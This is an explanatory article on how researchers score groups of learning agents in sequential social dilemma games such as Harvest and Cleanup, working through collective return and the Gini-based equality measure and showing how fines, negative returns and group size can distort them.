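# Social outcome metrics for agents in sequential social dilemmas: collective return, equality, sustainability and peace

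## Sequential social dilemmas and the problem of scoring a group

A sequential social dilemma is a game in which several agents act over many time steps in a shared environment, and behaviour that benefits each agent individually leaves the group worse off than cooperation would. Fisheries and grazing pastures have this structure. Each boat gains from one more catch, but the shrinking stock harms the whole fleet. Since 2017 researchers have built small computer versions of such situations, placed learning agents in them and recorded whether the agents come to cooperate. This requires a way to score the whole group, and many researchers use the four measures that Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*: collective return, equality, sustainability and peace.

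### Agents, rewards and returns

The games take place on a two-dimensional grid of squares. At each time step, every agent observes the squares near it, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward set by the rules of the game. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first games given this name. Its agents could step in four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still. Formally, these are partially observable Markov games. "Markov" means that the next state of the grid depends only on its present state and all the agents' current actions, and "partially observable" means that each agent sees only part of the grid.

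An episode is one play of the game, often 1,000 time steps, after which the environment resets. An agent's return is the sum of the rewards it receives in one episode. In the early work, the agents learned by reinforcement learning. They began with more or less random actions and, over many episodes, shifted towards actions that had brought more reward. Each agent had its own neural network and treated the other agents as part of the environment.

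These agents learned to maximise a discounted sum of their rewards. In both of the 2017 papers the discount factor was 0.99 per time step, so an apple 100 steps away counted for about 0.37 of an apple now. The return is not discounted, so an agent can have less reason to leave fruit for later than it would if it were maximising its return.

Much of the evidence about these games comes from self-play, in which all the agents come from the same training run or run the same program. In Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, a large language model wrote a program for playing the game, and ten copies of that program then played together. The copies share one program, so none can exploit the others with a cleverer one, and a program that raises the average return also raises the total. A later study of the same set-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), describes cooperation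 as a result of joint optimisation, not an equilibrium (a state in which no self-interested agent would gain by changing only its own behaviour).

### What makes the game a dilemma

The idea of a social dilemma comes from much simpler games, in which two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Four payoffs describe such a game. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Leibo and colleagues write it, R is 3, P is 1, T is 4 and S is 0. The game is a social dilemma when three conditions hold and at least one motive for defecting exists:

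- R is greater than P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R is greater than S, so mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R is greater than T + S, so two players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other.

The motive may be greed, when T is greater than R, or fear, when P is greater than S. The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both.

In a grid game, an agent cooperates through hundreds of small steps rather than a single action, so Leibo and colleagues applied the labels "cooperator" and "defector" to policies. A policy is an agent's whole rule for turning observations into actions. They treated policies trained in plentiful environments, which seldom used the beam, as cooperators, and policies trained in scarce environments, which used it often, as defectors. They then played these policies against each other and averaged the returns to get R, P,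 S and T. If these values satisfy the conditions above, the grid game is a sequential social dilemma.

A table of payoffs becomes unwieldy with more than two players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) instead uses two curves, which show the average returns of a cooperator and of a defector against the number of other agents who cooperate. Economists call this plot a Schelling diagram. The paper defines a game as a dilemma when three conditions hold. Each agent gets a higher return if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. A cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors. An individual gets a higher return by defecting than by cooperating, either when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed).

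Hughes and colleagues had to create cooperators and defectors to draw the curves for their own two games. In one game they blocked some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In the other they took away some agents' ability to do the communal work and gave the rest a small group reward. This method is reasonable, but it means that whether a game counts as a dilemma depends on how the researcher defines cooperation. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree and that the researcher has to pick a threshold.

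### Gathering, Harvest and Cleanup

In all three standard games, the agents collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. The games differ in what makes the apples regrow.

In Gathering, each apple reappears a set number of steps after an agent takes it, so agents can fight over the supply but cannot destroy it. An agent that hits a rival twice with its beam removes the rival from play for a while and has the apples to itself. Agents cooperate by leaving each other alone. Leibo and colleagues varied both delays and found that agents fired more often when apples came back slowly and when removed rivals stayed out longer. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to an apple.

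In Harvest, an apple regrows only if other apples remain near it, so agents can permanently exhaust a patch. Perolat and colleagues introduced Harvest as the commons game, and *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) traces how the name changed from Commons to Harvest and then to Commons Harvest. In the original version, an empty spot has a 10% chance of regrowing an apple at each step if more than four apples are nearby, 5% if there are three or four, 1% if there are one or two, and zero if there are none. The average wait is thus about 10 steps in a full patch and about 100 in a nearly bare one, and a patch that the agents strip completely stays empty until the episode ends. Later versions keep this dependence on nearby apples, but Hughes and colleagues use lower probabilities, and in *Gossip Agents* (2026) an apple also cannot regrow on a square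 where an agent is standing.

In Harvest, when an agent is beside the last apple in a patch, the group would gain if the agent left the apple there. But the agent would get nothing now, and might get nothing later, since the next agent to pass can take it.

Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, separates the work from the reward. Apples grow in a field, while a river elsewhere on the map gradually fills with waste. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and above a certain level none grow at all. Each episode begins with the river just past that level, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning brings no reward and takes the cleaner away from the field, where the others can eat the apples that its work has made possible. Waste keeps arriving throughout the episode, so the cleaning has to continue. In the most successful groups of five agents in their study,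 two agents did most of the cleaning.

Social scientists would call Cleanup a public goods dilemma, in which individuals must make a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which individuals must hold back from something that would benefit them. This matters for scoring because a group can fail at Cleanup by contributing too little and at Harvest by taking too much.

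### Tagging and fining

The beams in these games either tag or fine their target, and papers do not always distinguish the two. Tagging removes the target from play for a set time. In the commons game, a tag lasts 25 steps and changes nobody's reward directly, but the target misses the apples it would have collected, and the agent that fires loses a little time chasing and aiming. Fining leaves the target in play but subtracts from its reward. In the versions of Harvest and Cleanup that Hughes and colleagues built, a successful fine subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's.

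In earlier laboratory experiments, people could pay a fee to reduce another participant's score. Perolat and colleagues (2017) chose tagging instead because they thought a time-out was more realistic, as it acts within the game and not only on the scores. That seems right for a fisherman who drives a rival off his fishing ground, but it is less obviously right for punishment in general, since real societies do levy fines.

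Whether agents punish each other with fines or tags affects every measure that follows. One fine lowers the group's total reward by the value of 51 apples, even though no apples are lost. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues found groups that ate plenty of apples but lost much of the reward to fines. A tag changes the total only by taking an agent out of play for a while, and it may even raise the total if having fewer agents eating lets the apples recover. Peace counts the agents still in play, so it falls when agents are tagged but not when they are fined. If agents could only fine, peace would stay at its maximum however much they punished one another.

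Games with the same name can have different rules. In Gallego's version of Cleanup, a beam takes 50 reward from its target and removes it for 25 steps, and agents lose 1 reward for cleaning, which they did not in the original game. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes the version in Melting Pot, a suite of test games, as having seven players and a beam that removes its target for 50 steps. Scores from two papers that use "Cleanup" may therefore not be comparable.

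### Why a return can score one agent and not a group

A single agent can be scored by its return alone. Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent in a small commons game, and its returns rose steadily until it had nearly learned the best possible policy, which leaves enough apples for more to regrow. A higher return meant better play because no other agent could take the apples it left.

With several agents, the group's return could fall even as each agent became more skilled, so return was a misleading measure of skill. At the start of training, when the agents moved more or less at random, the group collected almost as many apples as it ever would. The agents then learned to head for the densest patches and harvest them quickly. Each became better at what it had been trained to do, but the patches died. At the worst point, the group collected less than half as many apples per episode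 as it had at random, and in a typical episode from that period the map was bare after about 500 steps. Returns recovered later, once the agents had learned to tag one another.

An agent's return also depends on which agents it plays with. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, had eight large language models play variants of Harvest and Cleanup with hidden rules, in teams of five. In the Harvest variant, five copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard productive for much longer than any other team of identical models, though even they exhausted it before the end. When the same model played alongside four different ones, its return fell to their level and the orchard was exhausted early. In the Cleanup variant, it kept cleaning when teamed with different models. The river stayed productive, but the models that cleaned least gained most, and Claude's return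 dropped far below what it had earned among copies of itself. With only three random seeds per game, the size of these gaps is uncertain, but their direction is what one would expect from the rules.

The Melting Pot suite builds this dependence into its tests. One test in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) puts fourteen of the agents under evaluation into Harvest with two unfamiliar agents that tag readily and harvest without restraint. A harder test uses ten of the agents under evaluation and six of the unfamiliar ones. A group that does well in self-play may do badly in these tests, and neither result is a property of any one agent.

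Perolat and colleagues concluded from their training curves that when agents' interests partly conflict, there is "no scalar metric that can adequately track the state of the system" (a scalar is a single number). They cite earlier work on learning agents but give no proof. Hughes and colleagues repeated the claim almost word for word a year later. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also repeats it, again giving high inequality as an example of what a single number can hide.

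The collapse in the commons game supports a weaker claim than this. It shows that individual returns are a poor guide to what the group is doing, but the collapse is visible in the summed returns, which are a single number. Groups with the same total are better evidence. For example, four agents that earn 25 each have the same sum as four that earn 97, 1, 1 and 1. Gallego describes a less artificial case in Cleanup. With too few cleaners the apples fail to grow, and with too many there are not enough harvesters to make the cleaning worthwhile, so two groups with opposite faults can earn the same total. The other measures could distinguish them, because rewards run out early in the first group, while the second is unequal because cleaners do the work and harvesters collect the rewards. Gallego thinks this is why a language model that saw all four measures wrote better Cleanup programs than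 one that saw only the average return, although the ranges across runs overlapped.

The claim that no single number can adequately describe a group depends heavily on what "adequately" means. Any summary leaves something out, whether it uses one number or four. The claim matters only if the missing information would change somebody's judgement of the group, and anyone who proposes a single score for groups has to argue that it would not. For now, the claim is a hypothesis supported by some suggestive examples.

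Du and colleagues point out that choosing a metric is easy when all agents share one reward, because that reward is the metric. When each agent has its own reward, someone must first decide whose interests count and how. All the methods they reviewed for games with individual rewards were evaluated on collective return, and most were also evaluated on other measures, with little agreement about which.

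The four measures from 2017 are the closest thing to a common set, and recent work such as *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) still reports all of them. Collective return, equality and sustainability can be calculated from just a record of how much reward each agent received and when, while peace requires a record of which agents were out of play. Many papers call collective return "efficiency" or "the utilitarian metric".

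| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Collective return | How much reward did the agents earn between them? |
| Equality | How evenly did the agents share that reward? |
| Sustainability | How late in the episode, on average, did rewards arrive? |
| Peace | How many agents, at a typical time step, were in play and not sitting out a tag? |

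## Collective return: what is added up, and what it leaves out

Collective return, written U, is the sum of the rewards that all the agents in a group receive in one episode. Researchers divide this sum by different quantities and must decide which rewards to include, and either choice can change a result a great deal.

### One name for three quantities

Perolat and colleagues described U in words as "the average over players" of the agents' returns. Their formula is different:

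U = E[(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T]

Here R₁ is the return of the first agent, N is the number of agents, T is the number of time steps in the episode, and E is the average over many episodes. The formula divides by T, whereas an average over players would divide by N. The same passage also calls U the "sum total" of all rewards, which would need no division. Hughes and colleagues repeated the wording and the formula a year later.

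Suppose that five agents collect 1,500 apples in 1,000 steps, at a reward of 1 per apple. The total is 1,500, the formula gives 1.5 per step, and the wording gives 300 per agent. If the numbers of agents and steps are fixed, the choice among these measures doesn't affect rankings or ratios, because they differ only by a constant factor. If either number changes, the three measures can rank groups differently. The second group in the table, with twice as many agents and twice as many steps, has the larger total but a lower return per step and per agent.

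| Quantity | 5 agents, 1,000 steps, 1,500 apples | 10 agents, 2,000 steps, 2,400 apples |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Rate per step | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Return per agent | 300 | 240 |

None of the three is right for every purpose. The return per agent shows how well off the average member is, but it tends to fall when more agents share an orchard of fixed size. The rate per step adjusts poorly for episode length in Harvest. A group that eats 500 apples and leaves the map bare at step 500 has a rate of 1 if the episode ends there and 0.5 if it runs to step 1,000.

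Recent papers report collective return in different units. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* gives a rate per step, Guo and colleagues plot the mean return per agent, and Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, give totals. Converting the units does not make the results comparable. The best Cleanup rate in the first paper, 0.31 per step, comes to 310 per episode, while Mohamed and colleagues report totals above 1,300. But the first figure comes from two agents whose cleaning beam failed half the time, and the second from five agents with a reliable beam on a different map. Even the episode length can be uncertain. Perolat and colleagues give it as 1,000 steps when they describe the game and 1,100 when they describe a recording of play, so 1,500 apples could mean a rate of 1.5 per step or about 1.36.

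### Rewards from the game and rewards from the method

Many methods for producing cooperation train agents on something other than the game's own reward. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) makes the usual distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic reward. Extrinsic reward comes from the environment, for example 1 for an apple. Intrinsic reward is an extra term that the researcher builds into the agent, such as a penalty for getting more reward than the other agents. The agent learns from the sum of the two.

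U should count only extrinsic reward. Intrinsic reward is part of the method under test, so a method could otherwise raise its score by giving its agents more of it. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) rewarded agents for changing what other agents did. If that bonus counted towards U, a group could score well without collecting any apples.

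Payments between agents need similar care. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent learns to reward the others for behaviour that helps it, and training charges the giver a cost equal to the gift. If one agent gives another 2, counting only the receipt adds 2 to the total although nobody has produced anything. The total stays the same if both the gift and its cost are counted, or if both are left out. These two methods give different individual returns, however, so the choice between them matters for any measure of how evenly the agents share.

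The same holds when agents train on a pooled reward. One baseline in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* pays every agent the group's average reward at each step. These payments are equal by construction and add up to the same total as the original rewards. But in Cleanup, the original rewards that the two agents collected were almost as unequal as possible, with an equality score of 0.06 out of 1.

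### Fines

Fines are part of the game, so the usual formula includes them. Under the rates that Hughes and colleagues set, the agent that fines loses 1 and its target loses 50. At these rates, 20 fines in the example above would cut U from 1,500 to 480, and 30 would make it negative, even though the group would still eat 1,500 apples. Thirty successful fines would be only 0.6% of the 5,000 actions that five agents take in a 1,000-step episode.

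The main reason to include fines in U is that otherwise a group that kept order by constant fining would score as well as one that needed no fines. However, the designer chooses the size of the fine, here 50. If each fine took 5 from its target instead, the same 20 fines would lower U by only 120, to 1,380. Agents would probably behave differently under smaller fines, since these deter less, but two groups that behaved identically under different fine sizes would still get very different scores. Fines in these games also destroy reward, whereas most of the money from a real fine goes to somebody else. It seems best to report both U with fines and the number of apples eaten.

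The reward lost through punishment can also affect the shape of a learning curve. In the commons game, where tags leave rewards unchanged, U started close to its peak. In the Cleanup experiments of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, every method started with a negative return because untrained agents often fired the punishment beam, though they soon learned to stop. The games differ in other ways as well, but comparing the two curves as records of cooperation would be misleading.

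### Envy and guilt in the 2018 experiments

Fines changed how a method was judged in the 2018 study by Hughes and colleagues. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists one of the study's two mechanisms, a dislike of being ahead of others, among the first ways researchers found to make learning agents cooperate in Cleanup.

The idea comes from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people care about their own payoff and also dislike inequality. Hughes and colleagues turned this into a training reward for agent i:

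uᵢ = rᵢ − α × (average amount by which others are ahead of i) − β × (average amount by which i is ahead of others)

Here rᵢ is the reward from the game. An agent's position is a running total of its rewards that decays a little at each step. A total is needed because two agents rarely eat on the same step, so comparing rewards step by step would show inequality everywhere. Each agent can see every other agent's total. The weight α represents something like envy, and β something like guilt. The strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05.

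This reward shows why U has to leave out intrinsic terms. Suppose all five running totals are at zero, every agent has an envy weight of 5, and one agent eats an apple. Each of the other four is now 1 behind one of its four rivals, so it loses 5 × ¼ = 1.25. The five training rewards for that step add up to 1 − 5 = −4, although the group has gained an apple.

The guilt and envy terms give agents an early signal of damage that would otherwise show up much later. In Cleanup, an agent that eats while others clean gets ahead and feels guilt, which it can reduce by cleaning, since that grows apples for the others. In Harvest, an agent that strips a patch gets ahead, and envious agents have a reason to fine it immediately, long before the bare patch reduces anyone's reward. Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the penalties, and the benefits disappeared.

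The experiments used groups of five agents. In Cleanup, guilty agents achieved a much higher collective return than ordinary learners, but envious agents did no better than ordinary learners. The proposed explanation is that a fine may push an agent to try something new but does not make cleaning attractive. In Harvest, guilt slightly improved collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. Envy improved them much more, and a single envious agent among the five was enough to produce this gain.

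But these are the groups that lost much of their reward to fines. Hughes and colleagues compare them with people in laboratory experiments, who also spend a great deal on punishing each other. Envy is a good solution to Harvest if judged by the apples eaten, but a wasteful one if judged by U. Which measure is better depends on how seriously one takes the 50-point fine, which the experiment cannot settle.

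Guilt has a different weakness in that it works only if most of the group has it. To simplify the study's argument, suppose that defecting gives 1 more reward than cooperating in the short run. If half the group cooperates, a defector is 0.5 ahead of the average, so a guilt weight above 2 makes defecting the worse choice. If nobody cooperates, there is no gap and so no guilt, which means guilt can sustain cooperation that has already begun but cannot start it. (The weight in the experiments was far smaller than 2, but each apple stays in its eater's running total for many steps.) According to the study, the first behaviour agents learn includes some cooperation in Cleanup but not in Harvest, which would explain the difference between the games.

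NIPS 2018 accepted the paper and published its reviews. One reviewer asked why a designer who controls every agent should not simply train them all on the group's joint reward, and whether a designer who controls only some of them would be wise to make them guilty, since others could exploit this. A second reviewer initially thought the results looked cherry-picked. The paper concedes that its guilty agents are exploitable. It explains that it studies how cooperation arises among individuals, a question that joint reward assumes away. It adds that an agent rewarded for what others do cannot easily tell which of its own actions helped, and that this problem gets worse as the group grows.

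In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, two agents trained on the average reward did better than selfish agents in Cleanup (0.18 per step against 0.12) and Harvest (0.58 against 0.49), but worse than agents trained on the paper's own blend of altruism and fairness (0.31 and 0.72). Training directly on U therefore did not produce the highest U in this experiment, though a better learning algorithm might change that.

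### What later tests found

Mohamed and colleagues rebuilt the 2018 agents with a newer learning algorithm and ran them on eight random seeds that they had not used for tuning. In Clean Up, the inequity-averse group reached a total of 964, against 248 for ordinary learners. This supports the original finding, although the tuning procedure settled on a weak penalty for being ahead because agents stopped eating altogether when the penalty was strong. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the running total, which makes an agent that has just cleaned the river look poor and one that has just eaten look rich, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

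Hughes and colleagues listed as a limitation that their agents respond to outcomes, not predictions. Mohamed and colleagues tried a version in which each agent estimates the others' rewards itself and adds a forecast of what they will soon earn. It reached 1,353. When they cut each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window, the size Hughes and colleagues had used, the forecast caused this version to collapse.

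In Commons Harvest, the inequity-averse group trained with the 2018 method had an average collective return of −1,935, against 211 for ordinary learners. Eating apples cannot produce a negative total, so the agents must have been fining each other. The 95% interval is ±4,576, more than twice the size of the average. One run near −15,500, or about 300 fines per episode, and seven runs near zero would give both figures. That would fit the paper's explanation that agents averse to being behind either almost stop harvesting or fire at one another. In that case, most runs failed because the agents barely harvested, and one run with heavy fining produced nearly all of the average. A median would have been more informative here.

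This experiment had seven agents instead of the five used in 2018, let each agent see the whole map, and used a different learning algorithm. It still suggests that the original Harvest result depends on its settings.

Two other comparisons are also unfavourable to inequity aversion, though neither is strong evidence. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, inequity-averse agents scored 0.14 per step in Cleanup, barely above selfish agents at 0.12, and 0.43 in Harvest, below selfish agents at 0.49. The Harvest comparison used one random seed, so the gap could be chance. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) lists inequity aversion among the methods that failed to learn effectively in its version of Cleanup, where two of the four agents always start near the apples and two near the waste. The paper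 attributes this failure to the need to learn from the collective reward in this version. Support for guilt in Cleanup is therefore mixed, and these tests provide none for envy in Harvest.

### Comparing U with the best possible outcome

A total of 1,353 is hard to interpret without knowing roughly what the group could have earned. The natural remedy is to divide U by the highest total any set of policies could achieve, which gives a score of at most 1.

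Comparing collective return with the best possible total works well in small games. In Yang and colleagues' Escape Room game, a door opens only if enough agents pull a lever. Each agent that pulls it loses 1, and each agent that leaves through the door gains 10. In the version that Mohamed and colleagues used, a group of five needs three agents at the lever, so the best total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. One of their methods averaged about 15.7 with five agents, or 93% of the optimum. With ten agents it reached 31, a larger total but only 69% of the new optimum of 45. Judged by its raw total, the method seems to improve as the group grows, but it gets worse relative to the optimum.

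The highest possible collective return in Harvest and Cleanup is usually unknown. Perolat and colleagues could draw the best route for one agent on a small map. With several agents, finding the optimum would require the best joint plan over 1,000 steps, with apples that regrow at random and about eight actions available to each agent per step. The fishing simulation GovSim has simple enough rules that its efficiency score can use a known maximum. In Harvest and Cleanup, researchers can divide by the best result found so far, but that denominator changes whenever someone finds a better one. Among the Cleanup results of Mohamed and colleagues, 1,353 is 88% of a rival method's 1,530 and 79% of the 1,710 reached by one setting of a different rival.

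Game theory has a related ratio called the price of anarchy. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) defines it as the welfare of the best possible outcome divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, two cooperators together earn 6 and mutual defection, the only equilibrium, gives 2, so the price of anarchy is 3. A value of 1 would mean that selfish play does not reduce the group's welfare.

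*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses Pigou's network, a standard traffic example in which drivers choose between a road that always takes one hour and a road that takes as many hours as the fraction of drivers on it. The second road is never slower, so everybody takes it and the trip takes an hour. If half of the drivers took each road, the average would be 0.75 hours. The price of anarchy, which is the average time at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average, is 1/0.75, or 4/3. The paper concludes that independently trained agents sharing a resource will overload it "by exactly this factor", and that better optimisation cannot help because no agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

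The price of anarchy works for Pigou's network but does not carry over to the grid games. It describes a game at equilibrium, while U describes what a particular group of learners did, and they may not have reached an equilibrium. In the commons game, the total fell by more than half and then recovered during training, with no change in the rules. The ratio is also unusable when equilibrium welfare is zero or negative. In the five-agent Escape Room, an agent that pulls the lever alone loses 1, so doing nothing is an equilibrium with a total of 0. The optimum is 17, and 17 divided by 0 is undefined, whereas U divided by the optimum is 0.

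The price of anarchy is still useful as a training target. In *D3C*, Gemp, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2020) derived an upper bound on it that agents can estimate while they learn. Their agents reduce this bound by learning to mix their rewards with those of others.

### One apple, one unit

The case for collective return (U) is that it counts every unit of reward equally, whichever agent receives it, and requires no judgement about how much inequality is acceptable. Where the optimum is known, U also shows how far the group fell short of it. Jaques and colleagues go further and call collective reward a clear signal of how well agents have learned to cooperate, because groups in these games earn more reward when everyone cooperates.

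A higher collective return (U) need not mean that agents have learned to care about each other. In Commons Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues included a control that multiplied each agent's own reward by a constant and used no information about the others. Its collective return was 302, against 211 for ordinary learners, so changing the scale of a selfish reward was enough to raise U by more than 40%.

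Equal treatment of units also depends on the units being comparable. Mohamed and colleagues ran a version of Clean Up in which an apple was worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. If the five shared 1,500 apples equally, U would be 2,100. If the two ate all of them, U would be 3,000. By this measure the ideal group starves three of its members. (The trained agents did nothing of the kind, and the two ate about as many apples as the others.)

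The most common objection to U is that it does not depend on who receives the reward, even when all the agents value apples equally. In Commons Harvest, one group trained to value the others' rewards as well as their own had a collective return of 657, more than three times that of ordinary learners. One agent collected about 560 of this, and the other six averaged about 16 each, roughly half of what ordinary learners earned. Most of the group was therefore worse off despite the much higher U.

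In the standard versions of Harvest and Cleanup, agents cannot give each other apples, so each agent gets only what it collects during the episode. The familiar economic argument for maximizing U first, that a large total can always be shared out afterwards, has some force where there are taxes or payments, but these games have neither.

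## Equality of returns and the Gini coefficient

Equality, written E, measures how evenly the agents share their reward, which collective return ignores. It is one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes and wealth. Perolat and colleagues give this formula:

E = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents) / (2N × sum of all returns)

As before, Rᵢ is agent i's return and N is the number of agents. "Ordered pairs" means that each pair of agents is counted twice, once in each order.

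### A worked case

Take three agents with returns of 50, 30 and 20. The gaps between them are 20, 30 and 10, which add up to 60. The formula counts each gap twice, so the numerator is 120. The denominator is 2 × 3 × 100 = 600. The Gini coefficient is therefore 0.2, and E is 0.8.

The score also equals a weighted sum of the agents' shares of the total, divided by N. The weights are 1, 3, 5 and so on, from the richest agent to the poorest. Here this gives (1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.2) / 3 = 0.8. *Study of the Wealth Inequality in the Minority Game*, which measures inequality among players in a simulated game, uses this form of the Gini coefficient.

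E weights each agent's return by the agent's rank, so moving one apple from an agent to the agent ranked just below it raises E by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, provided that the order does not change. In a group of five, moving an apple from the richest agent to the second richest raises E as much as moving one from the fourth richest to the poorest, even if the poorest has nothing. Somebody who cares mainly about poverty would want the transfer to the poorest agent to count for more.

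For the Commons Harvest group in which one agent collected about 560 and the other six averaged about 16, E would be about 0.29 if those six had equal returns and lower otherwise.

### The lowest possible score is 1/N

When one agent takes everything, its share is 1, its weight is 1, and every other share is zero. The weighted sum is then 1, and E is 1/N. If no return is negative, the lowest possible score is therefore 0.5 for two agents, 0.2 for five and 0.1 for ten. The Minority Game study gives the range of the Gini coefficient as 0 to 1, which would make the lowest E zero. That is a good approximation for a population of millions, but it is off by 0.5 for two agents.

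More generally, if k of the N agents share the whole reward equally and the others get nothing, E is k/N. If no return is negative, 0.5 is therefore the lowest possible score for two agents, while for ten agents it could mean that five of them share everything. This makes scores from groups of different sizes hard to compare. The two-agent minimum also casts doubt on the equality score of 0.06 for two Cleanup agents in the previous section, which the 2017 formula could produce only if one of the returns was negative.

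*Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) gives a normalised Gini coefficient, which multiplies the ordinary one by N/(N − 1). With this correction, a group in which one agent takes everything gets an equality score of 0 whatever its size. But the normalised score can change when identical groups are combined, even though no agent's return changes. For example, if two identical pairs, in each of which one agent takes everything, are scored as a single group of four, ordinary E stays at 0.5 but the normalised score rises from 0 to 0.33. Neither version is right for every purpose, so a paper should report which one it uses and the number of agents.

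### What changes E and what does not

Doubling every return leaves E unchanged, because the top and bottom of the fraction both double. Researchers can therefore compare E between a game where an apple is worth 1 and a game where it is worth 10. E also does not depend on which agent earned which return.

Adding the same amount to every return does change E. If the three agents above each receive an extra 100, their returns become 150, 130 and 120. The gaps stay the same, but the total is now 400, so E rises from 0.8 to 0.95. If each agent instead loses 10, E falls to 0.71. A game that gives every agent a fixed bonus will therefore look more equal than one that doesn't, even if the agents behave identically.

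E does not depend on how much the group earned. It is 1 whether four agents earn 1 each or 1,000 each. Results from a simulated fishery show how misleading this can be. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) trained up to 64 agents, which each chose how much effort to put into fishing at every step. The fish stock regrew according to how much remained. In some runs the agents also saw a repeating signal, like the day of the week, that was unrelated to the fish but could help them coordinate.

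In one setting with 64 agents and scarce fish, the group without the signal emptied the fishery after about 53 of the 500 steps and earned 101 in total. The group with the signal fished for all 500 steps and earned 1,517. Danassis and colleagues measured equality with the Jain index, which also ignores the level of returns. The group that emptied the fishery scored slightly higher (0.99999) than the group that kept it going (0.99912), and the difference was statistically significant.

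When returns are near zero, E can also change sharply between outcomes that are almost the same. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated 50 individuals who could contribute to shared pools with their neighbours on a network. When each pool shared its resources equally among its members, cooperation collapsed and average resources fell almost to zero on all four types of network. The Gini coefficient was close to 0 on three of them, where everyone was equally poor, but close to 1 on the fourth, because a few individuals still had resources.

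E can rise even when nobody gains. Suppose two agents have returns of 100 and 40, which gives E = 0.79. The poorer agent then fines the richer one, which lowers its own return by 1 and the richer agent's by 50. The returns become 50 and 39, and E rises to 0.94, although both agents are worse off. An experimenter who looked only at E would count the fine as an improvement, so what philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality is a practical problem in these games. E also does not reflect who did the work that produced the rewards.

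### Negative returns

In the original commons game no reward was negative, so E always stayed between 1/N and 1 unless nobody collected anything. Later games added fines, which can make an agent's return negative and move E outside that range. For example, an agent that eats 40 apples and receives one 50-point fine finishes with −10.

If three agents have returns of 60, 10 and −50, the gaps between them are 50, 110 and 60, which add up to 220. The formula counts each gap twice, so the numerator is 440. The total return is 20, so the denominator is 2 × 3 × 20 = 120. The Gini coefficient is therefore about 3.67, and E is about −2.67.

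When the total return is negative, E can exceed 1, its value for perfect equality. Returns of 10, −10 and −30 sum to −30, so the numerator of the Gini coefficient is 160 and the denominator is −180. The coefficient is then −0.89, and E is 1.89. If the returns sum to zero, as with 30, 0 and −30, E is undefined.

When the total return is close to zero, a tiny change in it can move E from a large negative value to a large positive one. Returns of 60, 10 and −69 give E = −85. If the last agent's return is −71 instead, E is about 88. An average of E over several episodes or training runs can therefore be meaningless if even one of them has a total near zero.

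The 2017 formula can fail even when all the returns are negative. For example, returns of −10, −20 and −30 give E = 1.22. The weighted-sum version gives 0.78 for the same returns, because each share is a negative return divided by a negative total and so is positive. According to the Minority Game study, that version works only if all the values have the same sign.

When returns have mixed signs, the study uses a modified Gini index from the economics literature, attributed to Chen and colleagues. The ordinary Gini coefficient is based on the Lorenz curve, which ranks agents from poorest to richest and plots the share of the total return held by the poorest agent, the poorest two and so on. If everyone has the same return, the curve is a straight diagonal. The coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area of the triangle under the diagonal. When some returns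 are negative, the curve first dips below zero, and the area between it and the diagonal can be larger than the triangle. The modified index adds the area of the dip to the denominator, so the result cannot exceed 1. When all returns have the same sign, it equals the ordinary coefficient.

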